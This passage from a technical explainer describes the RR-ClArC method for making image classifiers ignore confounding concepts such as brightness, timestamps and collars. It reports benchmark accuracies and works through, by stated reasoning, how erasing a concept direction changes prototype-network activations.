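Dreyer and colleagues kept the direction in the features and trained the later layers to ignore it. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the loss for each training image:

penalty = (∇f · h)²

Here h is the concept direction and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. The product measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly along h. This is the "right for the right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues applied to a concept instead of pixels, so it needs a label for each image but no masks. The layers that produce the activations must stay frozen, or the concept direction would shift during training.

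The researchers added artefacts to three datasets: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a hidden message in the lowest bits of skin-lesion images, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. The fourth confounder, shirt collars in portraits sorted by hair colour, occurs naturally. Each cell gives a VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images, then on images with the artefact.

| Method | Hand X-rays, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | Portraits, collars |
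|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8%, 49.8% | 76.2%, 34.9% | 68.7%, 43.5% | 93.7%, 82.8% |
| Pixel-gradient penalty | 78.8%, 49.8% | 76.7%, 42.8% | 68.6%, 49.6% | 93.7%, 91.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9%, 77.4% | 75.1%, 49.0% | 68.3%, 62.6% | 56.6%, 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8%, 69.0% | 75.2%, 49.5% | 67.7%, 60.9% | 93.0%, 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8%, 77.7% | 74.3%, 57.0% | 68.5%, 62.6% | 93.6%, 92.6% |

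With two other architectures, the researchers ran twelve comparisons in all, and in every one RR-ClArC had the best or equal best accuracy on images with the artefact. The pixel penalty did not correct for brightness, which has no location to mask. However, an EfficientNet corrected with RR-ClArC was 5.5 points less accurate on clean skin-lesion images than the uncorrected network. P-ClArC's results were much less consistent. It matched RR-ClArC on the timestamp in the VGG-16 but reduced the EfficientNet's accuracy on those clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Deleting a direction without letting the later layers adapt can evidently severely reduce a network's accuracy if the direction also carries information those layers need.

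RR-ClArC can also target a single class. The timestamp is irrelevant to "tench", a fish, but resembles the display of a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes with features similar to the timestamp, but RR-ClArC did not when applied only to "tench". ProtoPDebug can likewise forbid a patch for a single class.

A small gradient shows only that tiny changes along h have little effect, so a network could still respond to a large one. Anders and colleagues had raised a related objection to penalties on explanations in general, citing evidence that a network's heatmaps can be altered almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions. The accuracy on images with real artefacts is therefore the more convincing part of Dreyer and colleagues' results.

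### What erasure does to a prototype layer

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these methods on a prototype network. Dreyer and colleagues mention ProtoPDebug as related work but correct only ordinary networks. What follows, including the comparison with prototype editing, is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

Suppose each patch vector has two entries, the first entry tracks the sky, and ε is 0.0001. Erasure sets the first entry to 0. A developer can erase this direction from the patches alone or from the stored prototypes as well.

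| Prototype and patch | Activation before erasure | Only patches erased | Patches and prototypes erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky prototype (0.9, 0.1), sky patch (0.9, 0.1) | 9.21 | 0.80 | 9.21 |
| Sky prototype (0.9, 0.1), ordinary patch (0.1, 0.15) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 5.95 |
| Wing prototype (0.5, 0.8), wing against grass (0.1, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.61 | 9.21 |

Erasing both also improves the wing prototype, which came from a bird in flight and so partly encoded sky. Before the edit, it was a poor match for a wing seen in front of grass. After the edit, it matches perfectly.

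Erasure cuts the sky prototype's squared distance to the ordinary patch from 0.8² + 0.05² = 0.6425 to 0.0025, because nearly all of that distance lay along the first axis. The prototype's activation therefore rises from 0.94 to 5.95. With the initial weights of 1 and −0.5, the margin it adds for its own class rises from 1.4 points to 8.9 on a photograph whose best match is this patch. The prototype now detects ordinary patches instead of sky, so the developer has to delete or replace it and refit the final layer.

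Leaving the prototypes unerased avoids this jump. The sky prototype then activates at about 0.80 on both patches, so it no longer distinguishes them. But the wing prototype's vector still contains sky, which no erased patch can match, so its activation falls to 1.61. The next ProtoPNet projection step would also replace the sky prototype with an erased patch, which would bring back the high activation.

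LEACE's guarantee does not extend to prototypes either, because a prototype's activation depends on distance, which is not a linear function of the features. Suppose a feature is 0 in patches without the concept, and −1 or +1 equally often in patches with it. The feature averages 0 in both groups, so LEACE does not change it. A prototype at 0 would still activate at 9.21 on patches without the concept and at 0.69 on patches with it.

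### Erasing from the features or from the decision

Setting a prototype's final-layer weights to 0 stops one visible use of a concept but leaves the concept in the backbone. Erasing the concept from the backbone affects all prototypes at once, including those that nobody has flagged. In the Duke network, this could have weakened the seven yellow-square prototypes that a careful participant overlooked. It could also have affected the eight stop-sign prototypes that responded to the yellow square even though their heatmaps did not show it.

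The advantage should be greatest for context hidden in the features. Dreyer and colleagues reduced the effects of brightness and of a nearly invisible message in ordinary networks, so the same approach might work on the compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues studied. A developer who suspects compression can easily make examples by saving the same photographs with and without it.

For most other concepts, the need for labelled examples is a disadvantage, because someone has to suspect the concept before sorting images by it. Inspecting the prototypes could help, since the patches that most activate a confounded prototype would supply the first examples. Labelling patches is better than labelling whole photographs, because a square may affect only a few of the 49 patches, and labelling them all "square" would make the difference harder to detect.

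Erasure also risks more unintended damage. Unlike deleting a sky prototype, erasing a sky direction can change how a wing prototype responds. If pale plumage lies partly along the same direction, the network may lose a feature that distinguishes an albatross from an auklet. Refitting the final layer cannot restore that feature, because the layer receives only the prototype responses computed from the features left after erasure.

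Retraining the backbone can also undo erasure. The old direction may then no longer correspond to the concept, and the developer would have to estimate a new direction from the labelled examples.
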